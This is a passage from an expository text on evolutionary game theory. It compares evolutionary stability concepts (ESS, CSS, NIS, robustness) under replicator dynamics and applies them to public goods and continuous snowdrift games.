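Meszéna and colleagues explain the agreement by noting that, with two pure strategies, a mutant's payoff is a linear function of its strategy, so it cannot peak between the endpoints. Once a mixed ESS is established, the line must be horizontal, because any slope would give some mutant an advantage. Every mutant then ties with the residents, so the ESS stability condition applies to all mutants and is therefore the same as the NIS condition. Convergence stability also follows, because on a straight line, if x* does better than the residents,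 so does every strategy in between.

At a mixed ESS, a = 0, so the condition for p-superiority, a + (1 − p)b < 0, becomes (1 − p)b < 0, and the sign of (1 − p)b is the same for every share p below one. Neighbouring strategies can invade each other whenever b is negative, but the population never branches at a mixed ESS, because when two strategies x₁ and x₂ coexist at equal payoffs, the advantage of any third strategy z is a(z − x₁)(z − x₂), which is zero.

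The ESS, CSS and NIS coincide in matrix games because payoff is linear in a player's own strategy. Having finitely many pure strategies is not enough, since the three concepts could differ in a game with two pure strategies if payoffs depended on the square of a player's own probability. Cressman and Apaloo accordingly describe the CSS and the NIS as different generalisations of the matrix-game ESS. Strong uninvadability does not coincide with the other concepts when individuals can play mixed strategies, because a mixture of mutants can earn the same payoff as the residents.

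The tests also agree when selection does not depend on what others do. Suppose a plant's success depends on the thickness of its own leaves but not on its neighbours' leaves. Then b is zero and all three conditions require a to be negative. Meszéna and colleagues call models of this kind *optimisation models* and show that the best strategy is always an ESS, always attracts nearby populations and can always invade. It is also the best possible invader whatever the residents play, whereas in other games an ESS may be the best reply only to itself.

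Matrix games thus lie on the axis a = 0 of the (a, b) plane, and optimisation models on the axis b = 0. The tests agree in both cases, but there is an observable difference between them. At an optimum, residents do better than rare alternatives, while at a mixed ESS they do equally well. Meszéna and colleagues cite field evidence of both patterns. In a game off the axes, one has to check each property separately, unless a and a + b are known to have the same sign.

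### When second derivatives settle nothing

Most theorems about these concepts exclude the cases in which a, a + b or 2a + b is exactly zero. A randomly chosen smooth game would almost never meet one of these conditions, but the structure of a game can force it to, as linear payoffs do in matrix games. The outcome then depends on ties or higher-order terms.

When a = 0 and payoff is not linear, the higher-order terms decide whether the strategy is an ESS. Day and Taylor therefore give the necessary condition for an ESS as π11 ≤ 0, but π11 = 0 does not guarantee one. With payoff −x⁴ − xy, strategy 0 is an ESS because a mutant y earns −y⁴ among residents at 0. With payoff x⁴ − xy, the same mutant earns y⁴ and invades. Strategy 0 is convergence stable and an NIS in both games, so a fourth-order term that is too small to matter in most comparisons can determine whether it is a CSS or a branching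 point.

When 2a + b = 0, the quadratic game has no direction of evolution at all. For a = −1 and b = 2, the payoff can be written as

π(x,y) = y² − (x − y)².

Players lose by differing from their opponents, as they might if everyone had to agree on a meeting time. Every strategy is the only best reply to itself, so every strategy is an ESS and none is convergence stable. A population stays wherever it is. For a = 1 and b = −2 the signs reverse, and every mutant can invade every resident.

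When a + b = 0, a lone player of strategy 0 earns the same payoff as the residents, whatever strategy they play. For example, strategy 0 is a CSS when a = −1 and b = 1, but whether it can invade depends on the higher-order terms that the quadratic approximation omits.

If all the relevant second derivatives vanish, passing the single-mutant tests may not be enough for robustness. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel take from Oechssler and Riedel the payoff

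π(x,y) = (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴.

Strategy 0 is an ESS here, because a mutant y loses y⁴ among residents at 0. It is an NIS, because it earns y⁴ among residents at y, who earn −2y⁴. It is also convergence stable, because the selection gradient is −8x³. But if half the population plays y and half plays −y, the average payoff is 6y⁴, and a player of 0 earns only y⁴. So 0 is not evolutionarily robust, even though it displaces every neighbour when only the two strategies are present.

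Even the rule that an ESS and NIS must be convergence stable can fail. Consider

π(x,y) = −x⁴ + 3x³y − 3xy³.

A player of 0 always earns a payoff of zero. Across the population as a whole, the last two terms of the payoff function cancel, so the average payoff is minus the average fourth power of the strategies, which is negative unless everyone plays 0. Strategy 0 therefore beats the average in every other population, which makes it evolutionarily robust, and hence an ESS and an NIS. Yet the selection gradient is 2x³, which points away from 0 on both sides. In a population at 0.1, mutants at 0 and 0.11 can invade, but a mutant at 0.09 cannot. Strategy 0 wins if it is present, but small mutations would never produce it. The rule does not apply here because it relies on adding second derivatives, which are all zero at 0.

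### At the ends of the strategy range

The selection gradient need not be zero at a strategy on the edge of the range. If it points outwards there, the strategy passes all the local tests. In the earlier two-player public good game, giving nothing earns 0.25y more than giving y, whether none, half or all of the rest of the population gives y. Giving nothing is therefore an ESS, a CSS, an NIS and evolutionarily robust.

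In general, the payoff lost by deviating slightly from the edge may vary with the opponents' strategies, but close to the edge it varies too little to change sign. The quadratic game with a = −1 and b = 3, on the range from −1 to 1, is an example. Its selection gradient at 1 is +1. Residents at 1 earn 0.11 more than mutants at 0.9 when they meet residents and 0.08 more when they meet mutants, so they do better whatever the proportions of residents and mutants. The game has three ESSs, but only the two at the ends pass the other local tests.

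A strategy at an edge can pass the local tests and still lose to a distant strategy. In the same game, residents at 1 get a payoff 6 higher than mutants at −1 when meeting residents and 6 lower when meeting mutants, so they lose if mutants make up more than half the population. If the gradient points inwards, the edge fails the local tests, because a small move into the range raises a player's payoff even when everyone else is at the edge. The second-order conditions matter only if the gradient at the edge is zero, and they then apply to deviations in one direction only.

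## Which concept predicts where a mixed population goes?

The canonical equation follows a population in which everyone plays the same strategy. In most real populations, strategies vary. Birds of one species arrive on different days, and firms in one industry have different advertising budgets, so selection acts on a distribution of strategies. The outcome depends on both the payoffs and which strategies were present at the start.

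### The replicator equation on a continuum

Let E(δ_x,P) be the average payoff of a player of x who meets random members of a population P. The share of the population whose strategy lies in a set B then changes at the rate

dP(B)/dt = ∫_B [E(δ_x,P) − E(P,P)] P(dx).

With finitely many strategies this is the ordinary replicator equation.

The equation has no mutation, so the *support* of a population, the smallest closed set of strategies that contains everyone, never changes. A population can approach x* only if x* is in its support, meaning that some members play x* or strategies arbitrarily close to it. If a population spread evenly between 0 and 1 loses everyone below 0.01, as in the earlier example, the missing strategies never return, even though the population has hardly moved in variational distance. Van Veelen and Spreij concluded that if every population near P in this sense returns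 to P, then P must consist of finitely many strategies.

### When most individuals already play x*

Let p be the share of the population that plays exactly x*. The replicator equation gives

dp/dt = p [E(δ_x*,P) − E(P,P)].

If x* is strongly uninvadable, the bracket is positive whenever p is large enough and below one, so p rises. In the quadratic game with a = −1, the share of strategy 0 therefore grows whenever it is above one third for b = 1.5, or above two thirds for b = 3.

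A rising share need not rise all the way to one, and the published theorems differ in how much they establish:

| theorem | candidate | populations that start | what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomze (1990), general version | any strongly uninvadable state | close in relative entropy | converge in the weak topology |
| Bomze (1990), with an extra condition | the same | close in relative entropy | converge in variational distance |
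| Oechssler and Riedel (2001) | a single uninvadable strategy | close in variational distance | stay close, and converge in the weak topology if payoffs are continuous |
| *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States* | a strongly uninvadable mixture of finitely many strategies | close in variational distance | stay close and converge in variational distance |

If a population converges to x* in the weak topology, nearly everyone ends up playing a strategy close to x*. Convergence in variational distance is stronger, since nearly everyone must end up playing x* exactly. The relative entropy of a candidate state P with respect to the starting population Q is the average of ln(dP/dQ) over the members of P. When everyone in P plays x*, it equals −ln p, where p is the share of Q playing exactly x*. Bomze's starting populations are therefore also those in which enough individuals play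 exactly x*.

Bomze's general version requires the set of population states to be compact, which holds in the weak topology if the strategy range is closed and bounded. The extra condition is much more restrictive. For pairwise payoffs, it requires a constant c > 0 such that

∫∫ π(x,y) (Q − P)(dx) (Q − P)(dy) ≤ −c‖Q − P‖² for every Q.

In the quadratic game, the left-hand side is b times the squared difference between the means of Q and P. It is zero whenever the means are equal, so the condition never holds and Bomze's stronger conclusion never applies there. The theorem on finite mixtures does not require this condition.

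Eshel and Sansone (2003), in *Evolutionary and dynamic stability in continuous population games*, objected that Bomze's result covers only populations in which most individuals already play exactly x*. For a trait such as arrival date, very few individuals might do so.

### When everyone is near x* but few play it

Eshel and Sansone proposed a different notion of closeness, the *maximal shift* topology. A population counts as close to x* if x* is in its support and all its members play strategies within a small distance of x*, however few play x* itself. They derived a necessary and sufficient condition for such populations to converge, and described it as closely related to the NIS condition and slightly stronger than the CSS condition.

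The NIS condition is needed because the population's support may have gaps. In the game with b = 1.5, a population that contains only 0 and 0.1 settles on 0.1 if fewer than a third initially play 0, even though 0 is a CSS. Cressman and Hofbauer showed that, apart from borderline cases, a single strategy that attracts every nearby population containing it must be both a local ESS and an NIS.

Cressman proved that these two properties are also sufficient if some individuals, however few, play exactly x*. In the quadratic game, strategy 0 then earns more than the average until everyone plays it, so p rises to one. The same argument works for other smooth games when everyone starts close enough to x*.

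The evidence is weaker for populations in which nobody plays exactly x*, although some play strategies arbitrarily close to it. For general payoffs, the result depends on Eshel and Sansone's proof, and Cressman and colleagues report that they could not follow all its details. They give a separate proof for games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In these games, the population's average payoff never falls, which rules out cycles.

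Stability in the weak topology is an even stronger requirement, because it also allows for a few individuals playing strategies far from x*. Oechssler and Riedel showed that being an ESS, a CSS, uninvadable or an NIS does not guarantee it. They proved that evolutionary robustness does in games where both players receive the same payoff, and conjectured that it does in general.

### When the strategies fill an interval

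The CSS matters again if the population has no gaps. Cressman and Hofbauer proved this by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies, a method from classical game theory. One strategy *dominates* another if it earns more against every opponent present.

Take a = −1 and b = 1.5, and suppose that the strategies present fill the interval from −1 to 1. Against an opponent who plays y, a player of z earns

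(x − z)(x + z − 1.5y)

more than a player of x. Let z be 0.75 and x any higher strategy. Then x + z is above 1.5, while 1.5y is at most 1.5, so 0.75 earns more than x whatever the opponent does. Players close to 0.75 therefore outgrow players close to x, and the share above 0.75 shrinks towards zero. The same happens below −0.75.

Once nearly all opponents play between −0.75 and 0.75, the same argument applies again. Now 0.5625 dominates everything above it, then about 0.42 does, and so on. Ten rounds eliminate every strategy farther than 0.06 from 0. The few individuals who still play eliminated strategies have too little effect on payoffs to reverse the next round. Every strategy except 0 is eventually eliminated, so the population converges to 0.

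The elimination cannot begin when only 0 and 0.1 are present. Strategy 0 does not dominate 0.1, because 0.1 earns more than 0 against an opponent playing 0.1, and the intermediate strategies that would dominate 0.1 are missing.

Small gaps between strategies, however, make little difference. A uniform population at y can continue towards 0 if any strategy between y/2 and y is available, so a population at 0.1 is stuck only if the next strategy down is 0.05 or lower. If strategies come in steps of 0.01, the population may stop at 0.02 or 0.01, close enough to 0 for most purposes. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma) gives general conditions under which a finite system approximates the replicator equation on a continuum.

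The elimination argument works only if the best reply to any nearby strategy is closer to x* than that strategy is. When a = −1, this means b must lie between −2 and 2. If b is −3, the best reply to −1 would be 1.5, so nothing in the interval dominates 1. The population in the quadratic game still converges to 0, but for other smooth games with such strong reactions, the claim again depends on Eshel and Sansone's proof.

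### A bell-shaped population

The replicator equation has an exact solution if payoffs are quadratic and strategies start out normally distributed. Selection multiplies the bell curve by the exponential of a quadratic function, which produces another bell curve, so it is enough to follow the mean m and the variance V. For a = −1, Cressman and colleagues obtain

dV/dt = −2V² and dm/dt = (b − 2)Vm.

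If the initial values are V₀ and m₀, the solutions are

V(t) = V₀/(1 + 2V₀t) and m(t) = m₀(1 + 2V₀t)^((b−2)/2).

The variance always shrinks to zero. The mean converges to 0 exactly when b is below 2, so the CSS condition determines whether the population converges to 0. With b = 3, the population becomes more uniform while its mean moves further from 0.

Convergence is slow because selection reduces the variation it depends on. With m₀ = 0.1, V₀ = 0.01 and b = 1.5, the mean takes 750 time units to fall to 0.05 and another 12,000 to fall to 0.025. Under the canonical equation with a constant speed of 0.01, the mean would fall to 0.0024 by time 750.

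The NIS condition still affects individual strategies. The distance of the mean from 0, in standard deviations, is proportional to (1 + 2V₀t)^((b−1)/2). If b is below 1, so that 0 is an NIS, this distance shrinks and 0 ends up at the centre of the distribution. If b is 1.5, the distance grows, so 0 lies further and further out in the distribution's tail even as the population closes in on it. In the numerical example, strategy 0 earns more than the average until time 150 and less afterwards. Its density eventually falls towards zero, even though nearly everyone ends up playing a strategy very close to 0.

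With several traits, the CSS condition can be too strict for normally distributed populations. In the two-trait example from the previous section, a strategy repels populations under adaptive dynamics if the correlation between mutations exceeds 16/17. Under the replicator equation, a normally distributed population eventually reaches that strategy even if its two traits start with a correlation of 0.95. Selection first removes variation in the directions where there is most of it, so the correlation fades and the traits end up with nearly equal variances.

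### Where a branching population ends up

When a is positive, selection favours extremes and the variance grows. For a = 1, the normal solution has V(t) = V₀/(1 − 2V₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 50 if V₀ is 0.01. If the range is limited, the population collects at the ends instead.

In the branching case, with a = 1, b = −3 and a range from −1 to 1, small mutations lead a uniform population to 0, where it can split. A population that already fills the range splits without new mutations. A player of x earns x² − 3xm when the population mean is m. This payoff is an upward-opening parabola in x, so the highest payoff is always at one end of the range. If the upper end is too common, m is positive and the lower end does better, and vice versa, so the population settles with half its members at each end.

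On a range from −1 to 2, the ends earn the same when

1 + 3m = 4 − 6m,

so the mean must be 1/3. If a share q plays 2 and the rest play −1, the mean is 3q − 1, which gives q = 4/9. Against this population a player of x earns x² − x. That is 2 at both ends, 0 at the former meeting point and less than 2 everywhere in between.

This mixed population P* also earns more than the average in every other population R on the range. If R has mean m and average squared strategy M, the lead of P* is

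(2 + m − M) + 3(m − 1/3)².

The first term cannot be negative because x² is at most x + 2 when x is between −1 and 2. The two terms are both zero only for P*. Cressman and Hofbauer proved that P* attracts every population whose strategies fill the range. For a range from −c to d, the share at the upper end is (d + 2c)/(3c + 3d), which lies between one third and two thirds. The end further from 0 has the smaller share.

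The six combinations of properties from the previous section lead to the following outcomes. The middle column is for populations whose strategies initially fill the range from −1 to 1, leaving aside exceptional starting points. The last column is for populations with only the strategies 0 and 0.1.

| a, b | strategies fill the range | only 0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | everyone at 0 | everyone at 0 |
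| −1, 1.5 | everyone at 0 | 0 wins if it starts above 1/3 |
| −1, 3 | everyone at one end, depending on the start | 0 wins if it starts above 2/3 |
| 1, −3 | half at each end | 2/3 play 0 |
| 1, −1.5 | half at each end | 1/3 play 0 |
| 1, 0 | both ends, in shares that depend on the start | everyone at 0.1 |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same outcome in the middle column, although 0 is convergence stable in only one of them. Convergence stability determines whether small mutations first bring a uniform population to 0, but a population that already contains both extremes does not have to pass through 0.

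Branching can continue beyond two strategies. Cressman and Apaloo's *Evolutionary game theory* describes a model in which individuals compete most with those that have similar trait values. If the range of resources is wide enough, any finite set of coexisting strategies sits at minima of the invasion payoff, so each strategy can split again. The population eventually forms a continuous bell-shaped distribution. When resources run out abruptly at both ends of the trait range, branching can stop at a finite number of strategies, four in one example.

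### Can more strategies coexist than at the ESS?

A population may also contain more strategies than its ESS does. In the quadratic game with a = −1 and b = −3, for example, −0.1 and 0.1 can invade each other, so they coexist if no other strategy is present. If a single player using strategy 0 arrives, it earns 0 while the others average −0.01, and both old strategies die out.

Honasoge, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper Diversity, Species Richness, and Community Structure in ESS and Non-ESS Communities*, modelled competition among species. In their model, an ESS can consist of several species, each with its own trait value. They found the ESS, then held traits fixed and looked for larger sets of species that could persist together.

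Around a one-species ESS with a trait value of 1.21, they found that two species could coexist, for example at −0.50 and 1.90. Around a two-species ESS, they found that four could. They hoped for ten around a five-species ESS, but in 150 attempts they regularly got seven, got eight with some work, and never got nine or ten. They conjecture that two species can coexist around a strategy only if it has the NIS property, and they suspect that one of the five ESS strategies lacks it.

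The order in which species arrive also matters. Their four-species community has 14 smaller subsets it might be assembled from. Four of these cannot persist, and another four cannot be invaded by at least one of the missing species. The remaining six persist and are open to every missing species. Such communities may last a long time if traits evolve slowly. Once traits can evolve, the two species around a one-species ESS converge on it, and Honasoge and colleagues conjecture that larger communities do the same. An observer who counts species at one moment may therefore see a community that no ESS calculation predicts.

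### Does the dynamics need the ESS?

Milchtaich defends tests based on payoffs alone because they depend only on players' incentives, not on any particular dynamics. But passing such a test may be neither necessary nor sufficient for stability under the dynamics being studied, even in games with three pure strategies.

Taylor and Jonker's example showed that a mixed population can be stable without being an ESS. A version of rock–paper–scissors helps explain why. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, except that rock scores 5 when it beats scissors. The three strategies score the same when rock, scissors and paper are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 11. Under the replicator equation, a disturbed population spirals back to these shares. But this mix is not an ESS, because a mutant that plays rock and scissors with equal probability scores as well against residents as they do against each other,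 and it scores 1 against other such mutants, while residents score only about 0.76 against them.

The population recovers only because rock players and scissors players reproduce separately, which breaks up the mixture. If individuals can randomise and their offspring copy the randomising rule, the mixture stays intact and invades. Cressman and Apaloo note that a strategy is stable under every version of the replicator equation with this kind of inheritance exactly when it is an ESS. So whether stability requires an ESS depends on whether individuals can inherit or copy mixed strategies.

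Being an ESS does not guarantee that a population will settle there when generations are discrete, because the population can overshoot. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win yields two offspring, a loss none and a tie half an offspring each, playing each move a third of the time is an ESS. But if each strategy's share is multiplied every generation by its payoff divided by the average payoff, small deviations from equal shares grow by about 6 per cent per generation.

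The instability disappears if selection is weak enough. If every individual has one extra offspring regardless of the game, deviations shrink by about 4 per cent per generation. In this example, anything above a quarter of an extra offspring is enough to restore stability. Cressman and Apaloo note more generally that discrete generations behave like continuous time when the background payoff is large enough. The instability also affects only ESSs with ties, since a strict Nash equilibrium remains stable in discrete time.

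Continuous time does not guarantee stability under every rule either. Cressman and Apaloo report a rule for rock–paper–scissors under which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, yet populations near the ESS can spiral outwards to a permanent cycle. The claim in *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) that an ESS is stable under all such rules is therefore too broad. An ESS is locally stable under a narrower class of rules, which Cressman and Apaloo call uniformly monotone.

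Huttegger and Zollman mainly criticise the habit of listing a game's ESSs and treating the list as its possible outcomes. In their example, the Sir Philip Sidney game, a sender who is either needy or healthy can send a costly signal to a relative, who can then hand over a resource. At the signalling ESS, only needy senders signal and the relative gives only in response. The game also has equilibria in which nobody signals. These cannot be ESSs, because when nobody signals, a relative who never gives behaves the same as one who would give in response to a signal. If the signal's cost is too low to deter healthy senders, there is another equilibrium that isn't an ESS, in which some healthy senders signal and the relative sometimes refuses.

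Both alternatives are stable under the replicator equation, at least in the sense that nearby populations stay nearby. In Huttegger and Zollman's simulations, when the two players' interests differed significantly, most starting populations ended up with little or no signalling, and only a minority reached the signalling ESS. Huttegger and Zollman expect the same in many games where one player moves after another, because strategies that differ only in their response to a move nobody makes always earn the same payoff.

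Testing whole sets of tied strategies rather than single ones, as the set-based versions of strong uninvadability do, removes part of the difficulty. But no local test can show how many starting populations lead to each outcome. Huttegger and Zollman therefore recommend studying the dynamics directly, though they acknowledge that their own conclusions rest on the replicator equation. They also reject fixing the problem by accepting any strategy that mutants can tie with but not beat. In a game where all strategies always earn the same, every strategy would pass, even though the population would drift.

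## Which equilibria of public goods games pass which test?

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. For example, a flood wall also protects a neighbour who didn't help build it. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns sucrose into food, and Hauert (2004) notes in *The origin of cooperators and defectors* that cells producing little or none of the enzyme can also eat the food, and that they reproduce faster. Each player bears the full burden of its own contribution but shares the benefit, so it has an incentive to leave the work to others.

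Which contributions are stable depends on how the benefit and the cost change as contributions grow. The tests for a local ESS, for convergence stability and for an NIS all compare the curvature of the benefit with the curvature of the cost. They differ only in how much weight they give to the benefit's curvature.

### One comparison, three weights

Suppose that individuals meet in random groups of n. Each contributes some amount x at a cost C(x), and every member of the group receives a benefit B(s) that depends on the total contribution s. A player who contributes x while each of the others contributes y gets

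π(x,y) = B(x + (n − 1)y) − C(x).

The selection gradient is D(x) = B′(nx) − C′(x), so a contribution x* is singular if one more unit would bring its contributor exactly as much as it costs. The second derivatives there are π11 = B″ − C″ and π12 = (n − 1)B″, where B″ refers to the group total nx* and C″ to the individual contribution x*. Substituting them into the general conditions gives:

| x* is | if |
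|---|---|
| a local ESS | B″ < C″ |
| convergence stable | nB″ < C″ |
| an NIS | (2n − 1)B″ < C″ |

The weights depend on how many contributions change. In the ESS test, one player deviates and the rest of its group stays at x*. When a whole population shifts, all n contributions in a group change, so the marginal benefit changes n times as much. In the NIS test, the residents have shifted by v and one invader stays at x*. Total contributions differ from their equilibrium level by nv in the residents' groups and by (n − 1)v in the invader's group, an average of (2n − 1)v/2. The costs compared are those of individual contributions that deviate by v and by zero, an average of v/2. The ratio of these averages is 2n − 1.

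In groups of three or more, unlike in pairwise meetings, a player's companions may contribute different amounts. Close to x*, however, the effect of a player's own deviation depends, to second order, only on the others' average contribution. The earlier results about mixtures and invasion barriers therefore still hold for small deviations.

Returns are *diminishing* if each extra unit adds less than the one before, so that B″ is negative, and *increasing* if B″ is positive. This sign determines which of the three tests is hardest to pass:

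| increasing returns (B″ > 0) | properties of x* |
|---|---|
| C″ above (2n − 1)B″ | ESS, convergence stable, NIS |
| C″ between nB″ and (2n − 1)B″ | ESS, convergence stable |
| C″ between B″ and nB″ | ESS |
| C″ below B″ | none |

| diminishing returns (B″ < 0) | properties of x* |
|---|---|
| C″ above B″ | ESS, convergence stable, NIS |
| C″ between nB″ and B″ | convergence stable, NIS |
| C″ between (2n − 1)B″ and nB″ | NIS |
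| C″ below (2n − 1)B″ | none |

With diminishing returns, a local ESS therefore passes all three tests. A CSS can fail the NIS test only if returns are increasing. Evolutionary branching requires diminishing returns and a marginal cost that falls faster than the marginal benefit.

If the cost is linear, C″ is zero and all three conditions reduce to B″ < 0. An interior singular contribution then passes either all the local tests or none, apart from borderline cases. Most models of public goods assume a linear cost, which may be why the differences between the concepts seldom come up.

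An equilibrium can pass every test and still leave everyone in the group worse off than they could be. Suppose each of four players receives a benefit of 4√s, where s is the total contribution, and contributing costs 1 per unit. The marginal benefit, 2/√s, equals the marginal cost when s = 4, so each player contributes 1 and earns 8 − 1 = 7. This contribution is a strict Nash equilibrium with diminishing returns, and it passes every local test. But if each player contributed 16, each would earn 32 − 16 = 16.

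### A CSS that cannot invade

To find a public good with a CSS that is not an NIS, returns have to increase while the cost rises more steeply still. Imagine musicians who meet in random pairs to play duets. The more one of them has practised, the more the other's practice adds to the result, but each further hour of practice is more tiring than the last. With n = 2, let

B(s) = s² + 1.5s and C(x) = 2.5x² + x.

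The selection gradient is D(x) = 0.5 − x, so small steps lead to the singular contribution of 0.5 from any starting point. With B″ = 2 and C″ = 5, this contribution is a CSS because B″ and 2B″ = 4 are both less than C″. It is not an NIS because 3B″ = 6 exceeds C″.

Among residents who contribute 0.6, the payoffs are:

| contribution | benefit | cost | payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.240 | 1.500 | 1.740 |
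| 0.55 | 3.048 | 1.306 | 1.741 |
| 0.50 | 2.860 | 1.125 | 1.735 |

When the others all contribute 0.6, a musician who practises slightly less gains, but one who drops straight to the equilibrium of 0.5 loses. Only contributions between about 0.533 and 0.6 can invade. If every musician contributes either 0.5 or 0.6, those contributing 0.5 take over if they start as more than a quarter of the population.

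Everyone is worse off after the population converges to the CSS. When all contribute x, each earns 1.5x² + 2x, so the payoff drops from 1.74 to 1.375 as contributions fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The musicians would all gain if they all practised more, but each would prefer that the others do the extra practice.

### The linear game

Laboratory experiments mostly use a *linear public goods game*. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, describe a typical one. Six players receive $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone invests everything, each ends up with $30.

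Each dollar invested returns only 50 cents to the investor. If the other five players invest everything, a player ends up with $35 by investing nothing and $30 by investing the full $10. If the others invest nothing, those amounts are $10 and $5. Investing the full $10 therefore costs a player $5 whatever the others invest.

If the experimenter multiplies the pool by r in a group of n players, someone who contributes x earns (1 − r/n)x less than a non-contributor with the same co-players. When r is below n, contributing nothing therefore earns more than the average in every population where anybody contributes, so it passes every test, as in the earlier two-player game with r = 1.5. When r is above n, contributing the maximum passes every test. When r equals n, all contributions earn the same, and *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that only neutral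 drift remains.

People nevertheless contribute in experiments. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, treat this as a contradiction between the model and the data. A different stability concept cannot remove it, since all the concepts give the same answer here. Explaining the contributions requires changing the game or the way players meet, for example by adding punishment, reputation or the option not to take part.

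Changing the cost is enough to produce an interior equilibrium. If each unit still returns 0.5 to its contributor but contributing x costs x², a player does best to contribute 0.25, whatever the others do. This is an optimisation model, so a contribution of 0.25 passes all three tests.

Linear benefits are also unusual outside the laboratory. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, quote a review by Archetti and Scheuring that found no linear public goods except in artificial experiments. Hauert and McAvoy study a game in which each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the multiplier r changes steadily with the number of contributors.

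In groups of five with a contribution of 1, if the multiplier falls from 6 for a lone contributor to 4 when all five contribute, the pool is worth 6, 11, 15, 18 or 20, depending on how many contribute. Each additional contributor adds 6, 5, 4, 3 or 2 and gets back a fifth of it, so contributing brings a net gain if it adds more than 5. On average, it does so when fewer than one of the other four members contributes. The population therefore settles with a quarter of its members contributing.

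If the multiplier instead rises from 4 to 6, successive contributors add 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The critical share is again a quarter, but it is now a tipping point, below which contributions die out and above which they become universal.

If players may randomise between contributing and not contributing, the sign of π12 decides every test, as it does at the mixed equilibria of matrix games. Contributing with probability one quarter is therefore an ESS, convergence stable and an NIS when returns diminish, and fails all three tests when returns increase. In both cases, non-contributors earn more than the contributors in their own group. Contributors can do as well on average because each adds to their own group's pool, so they are more often in groups with a large pool.

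### The continuous snowdrift game

In the classical *snowdrift game*, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. A driver either shovels or stays in the car, and the population settles into a mixture of the two, as in hawk–dove, which has the same structure. *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) lets the effort vary continuously. A player who contributes x when the partner contributes y gets B(x + y) − C(x), which is the additive public good with n = 2.

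The continuous prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, has the payoff B(y) − C(x), because a contribution benefits only the partner. One's own contribution is then pure cost, and it evolves to zero. In the snowdrift game, contributors also benefit from their own effort, so intermediate contributions can be singular. Doebeli and Hauert give parameters for each of the possible outcomes when benefits and costs are quadratic and contributions lie between 0 and 1. In three of their examples the singular contribution is 0.6:

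| B(s) | C(x) | properties of 0.6 | outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7s − 1.5s² | 4.6x − x² | ESS, convergence stable, NIS | everyone contributes 0.6 |
| 6s − 1.4s² | 4.56x − 1.6x² | convergence stable, NIS | the population splits |
| 3.4s − 0.5s² | 4x − 1.5x² | neither ESS nor convergence stable | everyone at 0 or everyone at 1 |

Returns diminish in all three, so the results follow from comparing C″ with B″ and with 2B″. In the splitting case, B″ is −2.8 and C″ is −3.2. The cost curve bends down more sharply than the benefit curve, so 0.6 is not an ESS, but it is convergence stable because 2B″ is −5.6, which is less than C″. In the third case, 3B″ and C″ are both −3, so the NIS test is a tie. A lone player contributing 0.6 earns exactly what the residents earn, whatever they contribute. Raising the linear cost coefficient in the first example from 4.6 to 8 leaves no singular contribution in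 the range, and everyone ends up contributing nothing. Lowering it to 2 makes everyone contribute the maximum.

Doebeli and Hauert simulated 10,000 individuals with small mutations. In the splitting case, the population first converged to a contribution of 0.6 and then divided into high and low contributors, whose contributions moved towards 1 and 0. With these parameters, a full contributor earns 3.44 with another full contributor and 1.64 with a non-contributor. A non-contributor earns 4.6 with a full contributor and 0 with another non-contributor. Both types average 2.69 when about 59 per cent of the population contributes.

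Each player earned 3.02 when everyone contributed 0.6, so the split into full contributors and non-contributors makes everyone worse off. The argument for the branching case of the quadratic game also applies here, so this mixture earns more than the average in every other population on the range. It is therefore evolutionarily robust, although 0.6, the contribution that led to it, is not even an ESS.

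Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback named this outcome the "tragedy of the commune", by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which nobody contributes. Here, some do all the work and others none. Doebeli and Hauert suggest that this could cause conflict over fairness among humans. The conflict would be about single meetings, because both types earn the same over many meetings.

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, studied the reverse process, in which a divided population merges. In one of their examples, B(s) = 7s − 1.7s² and C(x) = 4.6x − x². If players can contribute only 0 or 1, a population in which half contribute is stable, and everyone averages 2.65. But a mutant contributing 0.5 would earn 2.825, so once intermediate contributions are possible, high and low contributors evolve towards each other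 until everyone contributes 0.5.

The payoff rises to 3.25 even though the average contribution is unchanged. Pairs used to contribute 0, 1 or 2 in total, and now they always contribute 1. Because returns diminish, the steadier total raises the average benefit by 0.85, while the average cost rises by only 0.25. But Sasaki and Okada found that for some other parameters, the uniform population contributes less, or earns less, than the mixture it replaces.

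They also showed that branching cannot occur if the marginal cost rises with the contribution. C″ is then positive, and B″ is negative because the snowdrift structure requires diminishing returns, so any interior singular contribution passes all three tests. A model that allows only full contributions or none may therefore predict a permanent division between contributors and non-contributors that disappears when players can make intermediate contributions.

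With more complicated curves, a branching point and a repellor can occur in the same game. In one example from Hauert's tutorial, the benefit is proportional to the square root of the total and the cost is logarithmic. A uniform population that starts below the repellor evolves down to the branching point and splits. The upper branch then evolves past the former repellor to the maximum. It can do so because the repellor only repels populations in which everyone contributes about the same, and the low contributors have changed the incentives of the high ones. In another example, the upper branch stops at about 2.1, well short of the maximum.

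*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) applies the same tests to public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages. In its model, the selection gradient crosses zero at most once, from positive to negative, so a singular contribution is always convergence stable. A separate condition determines whether it is also an ESS or a point where branching can begin. Data showing both low and high contributions can reflect either branching, which creates high and low contributors within one population, or a repellor, which sends whole populations to different levels.

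### Thresholds

Some public goods, such as a bridge, are useless until they are complete. In a *threshold public goods game*, the group receives a fixed benefit if its total contribution reaches a threshold, and otherwise loses whatever it has contributed.

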